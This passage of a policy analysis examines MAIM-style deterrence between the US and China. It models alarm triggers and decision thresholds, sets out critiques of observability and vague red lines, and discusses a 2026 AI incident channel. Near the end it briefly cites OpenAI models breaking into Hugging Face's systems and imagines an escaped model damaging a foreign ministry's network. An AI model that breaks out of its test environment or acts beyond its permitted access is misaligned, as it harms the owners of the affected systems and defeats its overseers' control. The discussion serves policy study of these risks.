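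One remedy is to require two kinds of evidence before acting. If capability and activity alarms were independent, both would fire on 54% of dangerous projects (0.6 × 0.9) and on 1.5% of harmless ones (0.05 × 0.3). The chance of danger after a double alarm would then be 80%, much higher than with either alarm alone. But the deterrer would miss 46% of the dangerous projects.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. A commercial company that trains a very large model to sell to programmers is likely to set off both triggers, because the large training run gives the model its cyber ability. In the extreme case where every project that sets off the capability trigger also sets off the activity trigger, the double alarm would fire on 60% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones, the same as the capability trigger alone. The chance that a flagged project is dangerous would then fall back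 from 80% to 57%. The errors may also share a source. A single misleading informant could tell a foreign government both that a laboratory has a dangerous model and that it is using the model for research. Two alarms are more informative if they come from separate sources, such as an inspector's test result and an electricity supplier's power readings.

### When the rival can choose

The worked example holds the 10% fixed, but the rival chooses whether to start a dangerous project, and its choice may depend on whether it expects the deterrer to notice. Debs and Monteiro (2014) study this interaction in *Known Unknowns*, using a mathematical model of preventive war. They argue that most large and rapid shifts of power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its adversary can see the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails.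 If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to build up in secret and present the shift as a *fait accompli*. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

The formula for the rival's choice in the opening discussion of deterrence can show how much visibility matters. There, *G* was the rival's gain from a successful bid for dominance and *V* the worth of the programme it may keep if it respects the line. Suppose sabotage always works and costs the rival only its programme. Let *h* be the trigger's hit rate and *a* its false-alarm rate. A rival that makes the bid succeeds only if the trigger misses it, while one that respects the line still loses its programme whenever there is a false alarm. Respecting the line is the better choice when

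(1 − *a*)*V* > (1 − *h*)*G*.

If *G* is 100, the permitted programme must be worth more than 42 under the capability trigger, 14 under the activity trigger and 88 under the intent trigger. With perfect information, *h* is 1 and *a* is 0, so any permitted programme worth more than nothing is enough, which matches Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case.

The activity trigger therefore deters best in this example, even though three quarters of its alarms are false, because a rival planning a dangerous project expects to be caught. It could lose this advantage if it were broad. A low limit on the size of training runs might catch 90% of dangerous projects but leave the rival a programme worth only 10, less than the 14 it needs.

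False alarms weaken deterrence as well as harming the innocent. If the activity trigger's false-alarm rate rose from 30% to 80%, the permitted programme would have to be worth more than 50 for deterrence to work, because the rival would probably lose the programme even if it complied. Iran's reluctance to admit inspectors after the bombing of 2025 suggests that a government may resist inspection once it no longer expects restraint to protect it.

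Debs and Monteiro's model fits AI imperfectly. They contrast military investment with economic growth that no government directly chooses, and AI has features of both. Companies build large data centres mainly to make money, and to respect a foreign red line, a government might have to stop some of its most valuable firms from growing. A threat can deter a government decision more easily than it can deter a whole industry. Still, better sabotage would not remove one danger in the model, which the rule with *w* in it also implies: a deterrer confident that its attacks will work has less reason to wait for proof.

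### Arnold's critique and the spiral of pre-emption

Jason Ross Arnold applied the problem of poor visibility to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025). In his example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In his example of a miss, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new design for its models.

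Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Arnold thinks governments should also track new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data. Tracking these would help predict a rival's progress, but they are much harder to see because they don't require building permits or give off heat as data centres do.

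The two countries may also differ in how well they can monitor each other's AI projects. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, and Arnold considers them easier to spy on than Chinese ones, partly because China's government faces fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance. The United States does learn something from the models that Chinese companies publish. Still, Washington might be unable to use a trigger that Beijing can monitor, so it might make sense for the two governments to choose different kinds of trigger.

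Spying can cause a crisis. Secrets stolen to check on a rival's progress may also be used to catch up, and the rival cannot tell in advance which purpose the spies have. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their AI look weaker than it is. This would be a rational way to avoid sabotage, but the deterrer might trust nothing it heard afterwards if it discovered the deception.

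The most dangerous case is when a government has partial evidence of a breakthrough. It may be too late to act if it waits for clearer information, but an attack now could be a response to a breakthrough that hasn't happened. Arnold adds that each side knows the other faces this choice. A government that thinks it would lose if attacked may strike first, and its rival can reason the same way, which gives both a further reason to hurry.

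The decision rule can include this fear. Let *X* be the expected loss from a rival's attack that the deterrer could prevent by moving first. Acting is then better when

*q* > (*F* − *X*) / (*F* + *M*).

When *M* is twice *F*, the bar for attacking is 33% if *X* is zero. It drops to 17% if *X* is half of *F*, low enough for an activity alarm to justify an attack, and to 10% if *X* is 0.7*F*, low enough for the deterrer to attack without any alarm. Once *X* equals *F*, attacking would be worthwhile even if the project were certainly harmless. Each side's *X* rises as it sees the other's bar fall.

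This spiral is probably weaker for AI than for nuclear missiles. A nuclear first strike could destroy the weapons the other side would attack with, but sabotaging a rival's data centres would leave its missiles and most of its hackers in place. The sabotage would therefore do little to prevent the attack the deterrer fears, and might provoke it. *X* would be large mainly if the rival needed the AI project to carry out its attack, for example because a new model was about to give it cyberweapons it lacked.

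Formal models reach conclusions similar to Arnold's. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperation. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. The prospects for cooperation improve when the model includes dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, which could give both a reason to work together to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

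According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), human players whose governments fall behind in one board game about the AI race sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". This is closer to the usual MAIM scenario than to Burdette and Demelash's expectation that the leader would be more likely to attack. However, the players do not have to live with the consequences of a war, so they may be more willing to start one than real governments.

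Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the dangers Arnold describes are real but attribute them to the AI race rather than to MAIM. They argue that rational states cannot avoid escalation unless they cooperate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They think MAIM's gradual responses, talks and inspections would reduce the risk.

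Their reply is convincing about where the danger comes from, since American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1963 without any doctrine of mutual sabotage. But a public doctrine can raise or lower the risk. If a government announces that it will attack certain kinds of projects, its rival knows better what to avoid but also has more reason to expect an attack. The reply also doesn't solve the problem that the triggers are hard to observe. Arnold himself regards MAIM as a useful starting point, and wants its supporters to add more measures of progress and set clear thresholds for action.

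### Precise and vague lines

Hendrycks and Khoja see less need for clear thresholds. Their main example is the vague American threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney trace a version of that threat to the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review.

The example is weaker than it looks, because foreign governments may have had little to gain from blacking out American cities in peacetime. The threat might therefore explain little of their restraint, whereas every leading power has strong reasons to build better AI. The threat also covers only extreme attacks. Delaney observes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of relations between states, so the vague line has not prevented smaller ones. A rival could avoid a response in the same way by automating its research a little at a time.

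Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the American threat could apply to sabotage of an AI project. If China disabled an American data centre with a cyberattack, it might be enforcing its own red line while crossing an American one. Neither government could be sure where the other's line was. That vagueness makes both sides cautious in ordinary times, but in a case like this it could lead a government to mistake a small act of sabotage for the start of a much larger attack.

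Hendrycks and Khoja add an analogy from law, where rules often use words such as "reasonable" without defining them and people still obey. They consider tax law, which is more exact, particularly fragile. But courts make vague words workable by settling disputes and building a record of decisions that people can consult. A rival unsure whether it is doing a "reasonable" amount of automated research has no such court or record to turn to.

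How well a vague line restrains a rival also depends on how severe the response would be. In a simple example, each extra point of AI progress is worth 1 to the rival. The rival knows that the line is somewhere between 60 and 100, with every position equally likely, and that the deterrer will sabotage its project as soon as it crosses the line. At 60, the next point carries a 1 in 40 chance of sabotage. If sabotage would set the rival back by 60, the expected loss is 1.5, more than the point is worth, so the rival stops there. If sabotage would set it back by only 10, the rival keeps going until 90, where the chance of sabotage reaches 1 in 10 and the expected loss equals the value of the next point. A precise line at 80 would allow more progress than the vague line in the severe case, and less in the mild one. This is awkward for MAIM, which would combine some ambiguity with an escalation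 ladder whose first and mildest step is covert sabotage.

A rival may also mistake a vague threat for a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so Washington might dismiss a real one. Gradual escalation could show that the threat was serious, but it would do some damage to both sides.

A deterrer can state precisely what it forbids while keeping secret how it would detect a violation. It might announce that it would respond to any model able to disable its nuclear command systems, without revealing which tests or informants it relies on. The rival would know what to avoid but would find it harder to prepare a misleading test result. This works best for capability triggers. If an activity trigger sets a limit on computing power, the rival can infer roughly what the deterrer will be looking for. If an intent trigger lists the forbidden statements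 precisely, leaders can evade it by leaving those words out.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards the talks that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on to clarify vague lines. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

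The two governments published slightly different versions of the agreement. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's new name for AI, while China's State Council described one for "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had also said both sides agreed to use the new name. More seriously, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would qualify and what the warnings would contain.

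On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

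In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. It is not arms control, because it has no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. Lonergan sees some common ground for it because China listed "strategic miscalculation" among the dangers in a 2021 position paper on military AI.

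The channel would be most useful after an accident like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. If a similar escape damaged a Chinese ministry's network, Washington could explain within hours that the cause was a failed test and help to stop the damage.

How much a message reassures a rival depends on how much the rival trusts it. When the laboratory tightened its security after a theft, Chinese intelligence officers put the chance of a breakout at 32%. If Washington reported the theft through the channel, and the officers thought a government hiding a breakout would be two thirds as likely to send such a message as an innocent government, their estimate would fall only to 24%. If they thought it a tenth as likely, the estimate would fall below 5%. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts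 see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the rivalry and American accusations of AI theft. Accurate warnings about minor incidents might gradually make a warning about a major one more believable.

The channel would help less with the other triggers. An incident report cannot establish what the chips in a data centre are computing, and the published agreement does not require either side to explain a large training run. Leaders could use the channel to disown an alarming proposal, such as the think-tank discussion of bombing Chinese data centres, but the other side would have to take their word for it.

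A deterrer could also use the channel to explain its own sabotage. If it had slowed a training run as a warning, it could privately tell the rival which activity had prompted the attack and that no larger attack would follow. The rival would then be less likely to mistake a limited attack for a more serious one, but the deterrer would have to admit to an operation it had designed to look like a fault.

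Governments may be slow to report even real accidents. A warning that a model has escaped and broken into foreign networks also reveals that the sender has a model able to do so. If the receiver has set a capability trigger on cyberattack, the warning could be the evidence that sets it off.
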